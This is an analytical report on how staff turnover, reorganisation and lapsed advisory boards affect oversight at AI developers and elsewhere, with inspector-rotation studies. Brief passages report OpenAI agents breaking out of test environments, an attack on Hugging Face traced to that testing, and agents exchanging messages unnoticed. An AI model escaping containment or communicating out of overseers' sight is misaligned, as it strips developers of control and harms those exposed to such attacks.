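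In September 2026 Chen said that OpenAI had shifted between 5% and 10% of its computing power from training to safety after several of its AI agents broke out of test environments, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026) of his interview with MIT Technology Review. The recent shift is probably larger in absolute terms than the old 20% pledge, because the pledge was a share of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. A 5% share today exceeds the pledge if OpenAI's computing power has more than quadrupled since then, and a 10% share exceeds it if that power has more than doubled. It has almost certainly grown by more than that.

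The shift still does not fulfill the original pledge, which was for long-term research on controlling systems smarter than people. Chen presented it as part of a response to security failures that had already happened. It also came more than two years after the researchers who were counting on the computing power had left.

OpenAI had promised to test versions of its models that it had fine-tuned to perform better in risky fields such as bioengineering. When the company published a new Preparedness Framework in April 2025, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed that it omitted this promise. He was glad overall to see the framework updated, but accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments".

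The change was probably deliberate, not an oversight caused by staff turnover. Although the new framework appeared within weeks of Candela's move, he had helped to prepare it, and the company likely noticed what it was removing when it rewrote the policy. Whoever made the decision may or may not have known what the fine-tuned tests had shown.

The same month, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. Even current staff could have trouble keeping track of the company's safety commitments. "I could never really tell what we had promised," a former employee wrote to Obsolete, adding that they also couldn't tell whether OpenAI had done it or who was responsible. The employee blamed the compartmentalization of the company's safety procedures, a problem that retaining every employee would not have fixed.

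### Does the Preparedness team still exist?

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. An OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin, who had written an article based on the report, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI, all reporting to Jain. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its story.

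OpenAI and the newspaper largely agree on the arrangement. The newspaper had also said that senior staff in existing teams were now responsible for particular risks, and nobody appears to have lost a job. They disagree on whether several leaders with one boss amount to a team. An OpenAI spokesperson had already described preparedness work as spread across several teams in April 2025, which makes the disagreement harder to settle. If that description was accurate, the 2026 change may have been smaller than the headlines suggested, or the company may have rebuilt a central team in between.

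How safety staff are organised matters more than what their team is called. Suppose the person responsible for biological risk learns the result of the hypothetical fine-tuning test, and the same fine-tuning might also undo the model's refusals to write malicious code. A colleague who covers cybersecurity would probably hear about the test within days if they shared a team, but if the two risks were handled separately, she would hear about it only if somebody realised that it concerned her.

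Separate owners may also together accept more risk than the company would. Suppose three of them each approve a model with a 3% chance of serious harm in their own field. If the three risks are independent, the chance of at least one serious harm is 1 − 0.97³, or 8.7%, which would exceed the limit of a company willing to accept 5% in total. The owners' standards can also diverge, so that "good enough" means one thing in biology and another in cybersecurity.

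Dividing the work has advantages. A specialist who sits with the people building biological tools will probably find problems sooner than a visitor from a central team, and the departure of one leader leaves the other fields covered. Jain oversees all the leaders, and under the 2025 framework the Safety Advisory Group receives the reports on every risk before a release, so Constantin may have gone too far in concluding that no single team now had the whole picture. Either Jain or the group could assess the risks as a whole, although Jain now has to find time for it on top of running everything else.

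The new structure cannot have caused the attack on Hugging Face, because the Financial Times dates the change to several weeks after the attack. Chen traced that attack and several related incidents to testing in May and June.

### Twelve launches

On 3 October 2026 The Atlantic published an essay by David Robinson, who had recently resigned from OpenAI's safety team. He had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). He had led the team's work on transparency, though some coverage called him the head of safety.

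Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson as writing that after three and a half years he was "among the longest-tenured employees at the company". Heavy departures could explain this, but so could fast growth. If a company doubles its staff every year and nobody leaves, only 9% of its employees will have been there for at least three and a half years. If it still doubles every year but 20% of staff leave annually, regardless of tenure, the figure falls to 4%. In this example, growth reduces the share of long-serving staff far more than departures do.

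The cause of a departure matters less for institutional memory. Robinson was one of the few people at OpenAI who could remember how reviewers handled the early launches. He had worked on a dozen safety reports and would have known where the wording had changed and perhaps what had been argued over, which a successor may not learn from reading them.

His main criticism of the company, though, was that it had never had safety expertise from other industries. In three and a half years, he had not had a single colleague with safety experience in a field such as nuclear power or aviation, according to Il Post's *Cosa ha raccontato il responsabile della sicurezza di OpenAI* (2026). He argued that AI developers should be run more like nuclear plants, with enough layers of backup that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote, as quoted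 in Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026). If he is right, OpenAI could have kept all its safety staff and still lacked the expertise it most needed.

Robinson blamed OpenAI's practice of "iterative deployment", in which the company releases systems and strengthens safeguards as problems appear. He argued that this approach guarantees periodic failures and that the failures grow as models become more capable. He also wondered whether he should have stayed to fight for bigger changes. He wrote that he and his colleagues had been sprinting so hard that they rarely had the chance to consider any. Even a reviewer with years of experience and standing at a company can be ineffective when the next launch is three weeks away.

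OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Robinson's essay is one person's account, written after he had decided to leave and with an argument to make, but it is unusually well informed because few people had worked on as many launches.

### How other developers compare

Several people who left OpenAI have gone to Anthropic. Former OpenAI safety staff founded the company, and Leike and Schulman joined it in 2024. Schulman said he wanted "to deepen my focus on AI alignment" and return to hands-on technical work, according to Fortune (2024). By February 2025 he had moved to Thinking Machines Lab.

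AI safety does not lose a researcher who moves to another developer. Leike kept his research skills, and may do more good with them at a company that gives him the computing power he needs. But he could not take the pledge or his influence over OpenAI's executives with him, and confidentiality limits what he can tell his new colleagues about OpenAI's models. A move between developers therefore preserves much of a person's general expertise, but the first company loses nearly all of that person's knowledge of its decisions.

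Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", according to Intelligibberish's *The Safety Teams Keep Disappearing* (2026). In September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, said he was leaving because both companies cared more about beating their rivals than about safety (Fortune, 2026).

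Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* reports that Noam Shazeer left Google DeepMind for OpenAI and John Jumper left it for Anthropic within days of each other. Shazeer helped invent the design behind modern language models, and Jumper shared a Nobel Prize for predicting the shapes of proteins. These are the company's best-known recent losses, and they have little to do with safety review. But they show how fiercely developers compete for researchers, and safety specialists presumably get some of the same offers.

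Microsoft and Meta broke up earlier teams that worked on fairness and everyday harms. Microsoft cut its ethics and society team from about 30 people to seven in a 2022 reorganisation and laid off the rest in March 2023, Platformer reported. The company kept a central office that wrote its rules on responsible AI, but lost much of the practical help the disbanded team had given product designers in applying them. In November 2023 Meta split up its Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to work on generative AI products. At xAI, half of the 12 founders had left by February 2026, but founders are a poor guide to turnover among safety staff, about whom far less is public.

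The most widely quoted retention figures cover all employees, not just safety staff. In 2025 SignalFire, a venture capital firm, estimated that 80% of people hired by Anthropic were still there two years later, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. If people leave at a constant rate, these figures imply that the companies lose about 11%, 12%, 18% and 20% of their staff each year, respectively. SignalFire promotes its career-tracking data to the start-ups it backs, so it benefits when its findings get attention. The figures predate the upheavals of 2026.

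The main public estimate of turnover among safety staff alone comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and a critic of the company. In August 2024, he estimated that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the long-term risks of AGI had left, according to Fortune (2024). He knew the people involved, but he had resigned over the same concerns and had to decide who counted as safety staff. Including people who filter harmful content or test ordinary products might have given a much lower proportion.

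Kokotajlo's estimate and SignalFire's can both be right, because OpenAI could keep two-thirds of its new employees for two years and still lose half of one small group in a few months. That loss would matter far more for oversight than the company-wide retention rate. Nobody has published a comparable figure for the safety staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind or any other large developer.

### Which came first?

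Departures and signs of weaker oversight have often appeared together at OpenAI. The departures may have weakened the company's reviews, or people may have left because the reviews had already weakened. Commercial pressure may also have caused both by shortening tests and making the jobs less attractive.

| What to look at | If departures weakened review | If weak review drove people out | If commercial pressure caused both |
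|---|---|---|---|
| Order of events | Reviews get worse after people leave | Cuts and overruled advice come before people leave | Both follow tighter deadlines or stronger competition |
| Typical failure | A successor misses something her predecessor knew | Staff see the problem and managers overrule them | Nobody has time to run the test |
| A reviewer leaves for family reasons | Reviews get worse | Little changes | Little changes |
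| The company pays reviewers to stay | Reviews improve | Little changes unless managers listen | Little changes unless deadlines ease |

The 2024 departures best fit the explanation that weak review drove people out. Leike's team had been short of computing power before he left, and he publicly blamed the company's priorities, as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. Kokotajlo told Fortune that his worries about the changing culture began before the board crisis of November 2023, when directors dismissed and then reinstated the chief executive, Sam Altman. Brundage said that limits on what he could publish were one of his reasons for leaving.

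These statements are biased toward criticism, because a researcher who leaves in protest has a reason to explain herself in public and one who leaves for more money does not. Schulman said he was confident that OpenAI and his old teams would thrive without him. Some people may also be polite about an employer they have lost faith in, which would bias the statements the other way.

Commercial pressure explains more of what happened in 2025 and 2026. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, though a company spokesperson disputed that its testing had become less rigorous. Google had not publicly broken up its safety teams as OpenAI had, but that spring it released a leading model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, without a safety report. In a July 2026 memo, Chen attributed the coordination problems to faster training and shorter release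 cycles. Both companies were under similar pressure and fell behind on safety reports, so departures at OpenAI are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer alongside the heads of safety and ethics among those who left OpenAI in the summer of 2026. An anonymous source told Axios that the departures were a long-overdue removal of underperforming leaders before the company sold shares to the public. The source may have wanted to reassure investors. Even so, a purge of safety staff would not explain why the chief revenue officer left in the same week as the head of ethics. Gizmodo considered the suspicion that OpenAI was cutting back its safety procedures to release products faster, but acknowledged that there was no direct evidence that this caused Heidecke's exit.

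The claim that departures themselves weakened review has the least direct evidence. No public account of a failure at OpenAI identifies something that a former reviewer knew and their successor did not. In the closest case, the team saw AI agents exchanging messages in May 2026 and did not realise it was important. An experienced colleague who had left might have realised this, or might have been just as puzzled by behaviour that nobody had seen before.

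Outsiders would struggle to find such evidence even if the damage were large, because companies rarely publish what their reviewers have forgotten. The explanations can also be linked. At OpenAI, competition for computing power may have left the Superalignment team with too little, which helped to drive out its leaders. Their exit led the company to dissolve the team, which left nobody to press for more computing power. On this account, turnover made an existing problem harder to reverse.

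### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI based its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra on alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. It made the decision about two months after merging safety into research, and after Heidecke, Achiam and Agarwal had left. OpenAI would probably have struggled to make such a decision if those changes had crippled its ability to judge its own models.

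It was also one of several cautious moves by OpenAI. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company disclosed early evidence that a forthcoming model called Astra might reach the highest level of cybersecurity risk in its framework. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, it confirmed that rating, which it had never given a model before and which required stronger safeguards. In late September it announced that it had paused training of its latest models. If OpenAI had only wanted to look careful, it could have chosen a less damaging step. It later said that pausing training and evaluation had put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

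This is evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that oversight collapses when people leave, but three details limit what we can conclude from it.

Jain, who announced that the model had not met the bar, had led safety teams at OpenAI before she became head of safety systems. Although the company had changed the reporting lines and lost several leaders, she already knew its models and standards. The case may therefore show the value of promoting from within as much as it shows that turnover is harmless.

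OpenAI was also under exceptional scrutiny at the time. It was still dealing with the Hugging Face attack, and the Australian government had complained that the company took 84 days to report a breach of the country's health-care system. In July, outside experts had told Fortune that OpenAI's models might already have passed the company's own red lines (Nolan, 2026). State attorneys general were investigating the company as it prepared to sell shares. This gave executives their own reasons to heed a safety review, so even a weakened one might have stopped a model with poor test results.

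The decision came when the model was close to release, which suggests that the final check survived the reorganisation. It does not show whether safety staff now influenced models earlier, as Chen had hoped, because stronger early influence might have caught the problem before OpenAI spent the money on training.

Outsiders can also learn more easily about the models OpenAI holds back than about the ones it should have held back. A better test would compare the objections its reviewers raised in the year before July 2026 with those they raised in the year after, including how many the company accepted and how early in development they came. OpenAI could do this from its own records. The comparison would be most informative for ordinary releases that outsiders weren't watching.

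## External advisory bodies: how they lapse, resign or are closed

Outside advisers can lose influence over a company even when none of them leaves. Suppose the company in the hypothetical case also has a panel of eight outsiders that meets four times a year. The reviewer writes the panel's background papers and has told it about the pathogen test. A vice-president reads the panel's advice and makes sure that product managers reply. After the reviewer leaves, her successor sends shorter papers that don't mention old release conditions. Then the vice-president changes jobs, and nobody answers the panel's next letter. A year later the members' terms run out, and the panel lapses without any decision to close it, because nobody appoints new members or books a meeting.

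A body in that state is dormant, meaning it exists on paper but holds no meetings and gains no members. The panel needed an executive sponsor to make the company listen and a secretariat to arrange meetings and supply information, but it had no say over who did either job. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, point out that external boards must rely on public information and whatever the company chooses to share. They warn that a company can delay information or hide the important parts in long documents. A new secretariat could do much the same by accident, because its staff don't know what the members used to ask for.

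Advisory bodies also end for reasons that have little to do with turnover. One test is whether a replacement who shared the predecessor's views would have kept the body going. Turnover caused the lapse if a new minister let a board end because nobody told him what it was for, but not if he took office intending to cut advisory boards, since a better briefing would not have saved it.

| Body | Existed | How it ended | Part played by turnover |
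|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AI advisory council | March to April 2019 | Google closed it after protests about its members | None |
| DeepMind Health's reviewers | 2016 to 2018 | The unit they reviewed moved to Google | Little, despite several changes of member |
| Axon's AI ethics board | 2018 to 2022 | Nine of 12 members resigned | The departures were a protest |
| Twitter's Trust and Safety Council | 2016 to 2022 | A new owner closed it | Little |
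| UK data ethics advisory board | 2018 to 2023 | The government let all the terms expire | Changes of minister probably contributed |
| US Homeland Security AI board | 2024 to 2025 | A new administration closed it | Little |
| US National AI Advisory Committee | Since 2022 | It appears to be dormant | Unclear |

### Terms that nobody renewed

The British government created the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) in 2018. Its early supporters expected it to become an independent body with legal power to scrutinise how public bodies used algorithms, but it never did. A former senior official told The Record (*British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers*) that by the time the centre was on its fourth prime minister and seventh secretary of state, ministers "weren't invested in what we were doing".

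Seven secretaries of state held office in about five years, an average of eight or nine months each. The centre's advisory board met roughly once a quarter in its last two years, so a typical secretary of state would have been in office for about three meetings. If the board needed six months to win each one's interest, it would have had that interest less than a third of the time.

The board changed more slowly. Ministers altered its role and membership in September 2021, according to UK Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2021). The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (2021) recorded 12 members at a meeting that October. By the last meeting, on 5 September 2023, the board had eight members. Seven had been at the 2021 meeting, and the eighth was Neil Lawrence, the interim chair. The 2021 minutes also list his predecessor, Edwina Dunn, as interim chair. In January 2023,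 Dunn wrote in *Reflections from the CDEI Advisory Board* (2023) that her time with the centre was coming to an end.

One member told The Record that the board learned at short notice, around August, that the government would wind it up. Lawrence said nobody had discussed the decision with him. Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford asks about Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2023) reproduces a written answer in which the minister Viscount Camrose said that the members had fixed terms, which ended in September. Both accounts can be true, because the government could have reappointed the members or recruited others, but the end of their terms let it close the board without dismissing anyone.

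Changes of minister probably weakened the board's position, but they do not fully explain why it ended. John Whittingdale, the minister who had announced the reshaped board in 2021, was back in government by 2023, yet the board still ended. He attended its last meeting and thanked the members for their work (Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, 2023). Ministers had by then turned to the risks of the most advanced AI systems, with a £100 million taskforce and an international summit on the way, and a board that dealt mainly with everyday uses of algorithms no longer matched their priorities.

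At that meeting, members worried that the summit would draw staff away from the centre's work on algorithmic transparency, which helps public bodies disclose the algorithms they use. The government said it would consult a wider group of experts, including former board members, instead of the board. This might give it better advice on a particular project, but an expert consulted on a single project is unlikely to notice that the department has stopped doing something the old board asked for.

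The government's new standing panel, the Responsible AI Advisory Panel, first met in March 2026, two and a half years after the old board closed, according to the Government Digital Service. At that meeting, members discussed the panel's role, ways of working and first priorities.

In the United States, Congress required the Secretary of Commerce to set up a National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee to advise the president. NIST, the federal standards institute that supplies the committee's secretariat, announced the first appointments in 2022 in *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee*. The Department of Commerce says members serve three-year terms and can serve a second at the secretary's discretion. The first members' terms would therefore have run out in 2025 unless the secretary reappointed them.

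NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee DRAFT Agenda* (2025) lists a vote on 28 January 2025, eight days after a new president took office, on a report of advice for his administration. By July 2026 the committee's web page, NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, listed no future meetings and no members, whose names were available only by email. The page still invited nominations, so the committee may be between appointments, though from outside this can look the same as dormancy.

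Most federal advisory committees expire after two years unless somebody renews them, but PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §9414* notes that the law exempts this committee and requires a report at least every three years. The committee can still stop working if the secretary doesn't appoint members or NIST doesn't arrange meetings.

### New owners, new governments and a reorganisation

The Department of Homeland Security set up the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board in April 2024 to advise on the use of AI in critical infrastructure (Gregory, *DHS establishes the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board*). On 20 January 2025, the day the new president took office, the acting secretary ended every membership on the department's advisory committees. In a letter released by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025), a senator accepted that presidents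 may choose their own advisers, but objected that no qualified replacements were ready. The department then abolished the board and seven other bodies, effective 7 March (Department of Homeland Security, *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees*, 2025).

The new administration was cutting committees of all kinds. Michigan Public's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (2026) counts more than 100 science-focused committees among those cut, including a long COVID group whose members learned of its end by email. Losing an official who understood the AI board is therefore unlikely to have made much difference, though an official with the old administration's views would probably have kept it.

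Twitter's Trust and Safety Council is harder to classify, because the company changed owners while the council's contacts there were leaving. Twitter formed the council in 2016 to advise on problems such as hate speech, child exploitation and self-harm. It had about 100 member organisations and no power over decisions (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2022, *Musk’s Twitter dissolves its Trust and Safety Council*). Elon Musk bought the company in late October 2022. By mid-December he had laid off about half the staff, and more than 1,000 others had resigned, including Yoel Roth, the head of trust and safety (Dang, 2022, *Twitter dissolves Trust and Safety Council*).

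In CDT's *Joint Statement on the Disbanding of the Twitter Trust and Safety Council* (2022), 16 former members say Twitter never consulted the full council after the sale and repeatedly rescheduled its meetings. Three members resigned publicly on 8 December, saying users' safety was declining. Four days later the company disbanded the council by email, less than an hour before a scheduled meeting.

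The loss of its main contact, Yoel Roth, could explain why Twitter's Trust and Safety Council went six weeks without a meeting, but the company had already replaced him and told members that his successor, Ella Irwin, would attend. Senior staff had also assured members that the company wanted to keep working with them. The relationship might have recovered if Twitter's new leadership had wanted advice from a council. The members' resignations may have hastened the council's closure, but they came after the weeks of neglect and cannot have caused that neglect.

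DeepMind Health's review panel handled turnover among its members well, but the panel still ended. DeepMind Health, a unit of the AI company DeepMind that made software for hospitals, set up the panel in 2016. Its nine members did not have to sign non-disclosure agreements. They could commission outside experts at the company's expense, and they ordered a legal opinion and a security review. The company required only that they publish an annual report.

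By June 2018, four of the nine members of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel were leaving or had left. Julian Huppert, the chair, was stepping down under the panel's self-imposed term limit, and three newcomers were replacing other members. The panel's second report (2018) revisited its 2017 concerns and printed many of the company's responses. It also set out 12 principles, such as transparency and reasonable profit, against which the panel planned to judge the company every year. A new reviewer would therefore have had a written standard to apply and a list of the company's promises to check.

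Five months later, DeepMind announced in *Scaling Streams with Google* (Hassabis, Suleyman and King, 2018) that the team behind its main hospital app was joining its parent company, Google. Research Professional News reported that the move would end the panel. The reorganisation removed the reviewers who had complained two years running that DeepMind Health did not explain its relationship with Google clearly enough. The principles and old recommendations survived in the published reports, but no panel remained to check whether Google was following them.

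### Leaving in protest

Google closed its external AI advisory council nine days after announcing it, before the council could build up any knowledge that turnover could destroy. In March 2019, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) named eight members, who were to meet four times that year and discuss subjects such as facial recognition. Within a week, one member had withdrawn and Google employees had petitioned against another, according to Time. The dispute was about whom the company had chosen, so longer terms or better handover notes would have made no difference.

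For years, an ethics board of academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials advised Axon, which makes Taser stun weapons and police body cameras. The board had no power beyond giving advice, and it met formally only twice a year, with informal contact in between. But in Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), its members credit their influence for Axon's decisions to keep facial recognition out of its products and to withdraw a tool that collected data from social media.

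In spring 2022 Axon's ethics board considered a small trial of drones armed with Tasers, which police would use only where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. It voted 8–4 against the trial. Its members knew that Axon might go ahead anyway, and had begun writing a public report on the controls a trial would need. On 2 June, after a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, the company announced a far larger plan to station drones in schools and other public places, with constant camera surveillance. The board had never discussed that use. In The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), Barry Friedman, the board's former chair, said he had "begged" the chief executive to consult the board first, as its operating principles required.

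Nine members resigned four days later, including Miles Brundage, who would also resign from OpenAI in 2024. Schuett and colleagues count nine out of eleven, but the 8–4 vote implies that the board had 12 members and that at least one of the nine had supported the original trial. The resignations therefore cannot have been only a protest against armed drones. The members objected at least as much to the company ignoring its promise to consult them.

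Nine members of Axon's ethics board resigned because the company had bypassed the board. Their departure had an effect, since Axon halted its Taser drone plan the same week (MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022)). But once they had resigned, they could no longer use the threat of resignation to influence the company. In 2023 Axon said it still saw opportunities for robots with "less-lethal" weapons, and it bought a maker of drones for military and police use.

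The replacement council, which Axon announced in September 2022, is less independent than the old board. An Axon executive leads it, and it advises on a limited number of products each year. In September 2023, The Markup found that the old board's reports were no longer on Axon's website and that the new council had published neither reports nor operating principles. A new adviser would have had trouble learning from the site what the old board had recommended and why.

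The old board's secretariat probably helped to limit that loss. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school that Friedman founded, had organised the board's meetings, done research and drafted its reports. The project's staff did not work for Axon, so they kept their knowledge of the board's work when the board collapsed. The resignation statement is on the project's website, which Axon cannot edit. In January 2023 the former members published a further report on armed drones, which recommended accuracy thresholds and approval by local lawmakers.

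The board's advice led Axon to keep facial recognition off its cameras in 2019, but EFF, a digital rights group, says the company continued to research it. Axon has since begun a trial with police in Edmonton, Canada, which its chief executive describes as "early-stage field research". Friedman told the Associated Press that he was concerned about the lack of public debate and expert vetting. As a former member, he can repeat the board's 2019 reasons to reporters, but he no longer has meetings at which Axon has to answer them.

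### What formal power protects

Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on whether Facebook and Instagram were right to remove or keep particular posts, would be harder to close by email. According to Schuett and colleagues, as of 2023 Meta funded a trust several years in advance, and the trust funded a separate company that contracted with the board's members. The board then had 22 members and an annual budget of $20 million. Members serve three-year terms, renewable twice under the board's rules. If the executive who championed the board left Meta, the members would still have the money and staff to meet.

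Meta's Oversight Board is funded through a trust, and its rulings on individual posts bind the company. Schuett and colleagues could find no other ethics board with binding decisions. Twitter's Trust and Safety Council advised on similar problems without either protection. But Meta appoints the trustees and must decide whether to provide more funding when the money runs out. The rulings also cover only the posts that the board reviews, so a new chief executive who disliked its views could respect every ruling and ignore its advice on everything else.

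Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust depends less on any one trustee, because much of its power comes from choosing some of the company's directors. A trustee who resigns takes her understanding of the company with her, but the directors she helped to choose remain on the board. This protects the Trust's long-term influence better than its influence over a particular release decision. The Trust usually sees a Risk Report only after the company has decided, so a new trustee who spotted a missing test would often be too late to change that decision, though she could raise the omission before the next one.

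OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee kept its right to delay a release through personnel changes in 2026. Several of the company's senior safety staff left in July, and Paul Christiano joined the committee in September, sharing that right from his first day. Members of Axon's board had no comparable power. OpenAI staff raised the concerns that led the company to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra in September, so the episode is little evidence of what the committee's power achieved.

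The committee's weak point is still its reliance on company employees for information. Suppose an experienced head of safety always told the committee when a test had been cut short, but her successor reports only the final scores. The committee could still delay a release, but it wouldn't know about a shortened test that might give it reason to.

Formal power has therefore protected these bodies' existence and legal rights better than it can protect their usefulness. The National AI Advisory Committee is the clearest example, since it appears to have stopped meeting even though a law requires it to exist. The comparison with purely advisory bodies is also uneven, because a company willing to bind itself may already care more about oversight, and its board might have lasted longer even without the legal power.

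### Choosing how members join and leave

Schuett and colleagues describe three ways a member can leave a board: her term expires, she resigns, or somebody removes her. They recommend that removal require both a special majority and a special reason, such as a breach of the code of conduct, and that no member be removed for the substance of her decisions. These rules would protect an individual critic, but they would have done little for the bodies that closed, because the owner or minister ended the whole body or ended every membership on the same day.

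A company can also drop a critic by not reappointing her, so the length of the term and who decides on renewal matter as much as the removal rule. A member of Meta's board could serve nine years and face two renewals. Under the 2018 plan for DeepMind Health, reviewers would have had one-year appointments for up to three years, with up to two renewals in a third of the time. If a company executive decides on renewal, a reviewer who wants to stay has a reason to be careful about what she publishes. A single long term with no renewal would remove that pressure, but every member would have to leave just when she knew the company best.

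Schuett and colleagues argue that letting the board choose its own new members makes it more independent, since a company that picks them can gradually change the board's direction. At DeepMind Health, the panel's chair and a company representative were to nominate candidates together, but the head of applied AI had the final say. A board that chooses its own members, however, may pick people who think as the existing members do, and could go on missing whatever the first members missed. Google's experience suggests taking particular care over the first appointments. Schuett and colleagues favour leaving these to a separate formation committee with the time and expertise to make them, as Meta had.

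Pay also affects turnover. DeepMind Health's reviewers worked unpaid at first to show their independence. They warned that this could not last as the work became more complex, and proposed paying each reviewer £6,157 a year. Axon paid its members $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended, while Meta's board members reportedly earn six-figure salaries. An unpaid expert can leave easily, which makes her threat to resign more believable. But she may also leave because she is busy, and the company may then lose the only member who understood a particular risk.

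None of these choices helps if the members cannot meet. Schuett and colleagues warn that a board that can hold special meetings only at the company's request may be unable to respond to an emergency. The same rule lets the company make the board dormant by no longer requesting meetings. A charter could let any three members call a meeting and require the company to send someone who can answer questions. Staggered terms would also prevent what happened at the CDEI, where every seat fell vacant at once.

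A charter could also require three months' notice before a board is closed, published reasons for the closure, and a copy of the board's papers kept at an outside institution. A new owner might break these terms, but would have to do so openly. With three months' notice, Twitter's council would at least have held the meeting it had been waiting for since October.

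## When new people improve oversight

Long terms and protection from removal help an overseer who does the job well, but they also protect one who has stopped looking closely. Suppose the reviewer in the hypothetical case stays for another six years. She tests for fine-tuning attacks before every launch because she once saw a serious one, but spends little time on failures she has never seen. The engineers know which tests she will ask for and prepare for those. She likes the product managers and accepts explanations from them that she would have questioned in her first year. She also approved most of the safeguards now in use, so finding a weak one would mean admitting a mistake.

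She could do all this without being dishonest, and her manager might notice only that reviews go smoothly. Her knowledge of the company includes beliefs about what is safe to skip. If those beliefs are out of date, a successor who has never heard them may do the job better. Researchers have tested this idea on inspectors, who visit many sites and leave dated records.

### The same inspector at the same plant

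The FDA inspects factories that make medical devices. Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, asked how well the results predicted later recalls, in which a company withdraws or corrects a faulty product. They matched 4,767 inspections from 2000 to 2006 with 2,863 recalls.

They use a Cox model to estimate how much each feature of a plant or inspection multiplies the hazard of a recall, which is roughly the chance that a plant has one on a given day. The model adjusts for differences such as the number of products a plant makes and its recent recalls, and it allows for more than one recall per plant.

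| Investigator's visit to the plant | Inspections | Recall hazard compared with a first visit |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3,197 | – |
| Second | 1,285 | 21% higher |
| Third | 171 | 57% higher |

If a plant had a 10% chance of a recall in the year after a first visit, these increases would raise it to about 12% after a second visit and 15% after a third. The 57% increase for third visits is larger than the 46% that two 21% increases would produce, but it is much less certain than the 21% because third visits were rare.

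Inspection results also became less informative. Anderson (2017) reports in *UI study* that when an investigator was new to a plant, a good result meant a 31% lower risk of recall than a bad one. On repeat visits, the results no longer predicted recalls. Yet Ball and colleagues show in their appendix that returning investigators were about as likely as newcomers to decide that a plant needed official action, the most serious outcome. A supervisor who checked only how often each investigator made that decision would not have noticed that the results had become less informative.

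Siemsen suggested that plant managers grow familiar with a returning investigator and relax their standards. Alternatively, the FDA may have sent the same people back to the most troublesome plants. The researchers found no sign that recent recalls or bad inspection results led to repeat visits by the same person. But the FDA did not assign investigators at random, so the plants could have differed in ways the researchers did not detect.

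Familiarity with a plant may not be harmful in itself; more of the harm seems to come from consecutive inspections by the same investigator. In 1,147 of the 1,570 repeat visits, the investigator had also done the plant's previous inspection, and each such visit was associated with a recall hazard about 22% higher. In the other 423, a colleague had inspected the plant in between, and each visit was associated with a hazard about 40% lower, perhaps because the colleague's report gave the returning investigator something to check her own impressions against. The 40% estimate rests on few visits.

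INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017) reports the researchers' estimate that never sending an investigator back to the same plant would prevent about 100 recalls a year, for $800,000 in extra travel. That is about $8,000 per recall prevented, if the repeat visits cause the recalls.

Restaurant inspections in Florida show a similar pattern. *A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2018) found that a new inspector reported 13–18% more violations than the previous inspector had on a second visit, after allowing for differences in strictness. The paper ruled out regulatory capture, in which inspectors come to serve the businesses they inspect, and concluded that people probably pay closer attention on a first visit. Restaurants had also learned what each inspector cared about and concentrated on that, much as the engineers do in the hypothetical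 case.

### Knowing a factory and knowing the job

Global brands hire auditors to check for child labour, blocked fire exits and unpaid wages at their suppliers. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 of these audits, which one large firm carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. It compared each factory with itself over time and allowed for factories' tendency to improve from one audit to the next. Teams that included someone who had audited the factory before reported 4% fewer violations, or about 6.2 instead of 6.5. The firm assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, so it probably wasn't sending returning auditors to factories that had fewer violations anyway.

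Inexperienced teams also reported fewer violations. The number rose with the tenure of the team's longest-serving member, though by less each year. The published coefficients imply that a team whose longest-serving member had five years at the firm would report about 20% more violations than one whose longest-serving member had one year, and that the gain would level off at around nine years. Teams also reported roughly one more violation for every seven extra courses their best-trained member had taken in skills such as spotting a manipulated payroll. Graduate degrees made no clear difference.

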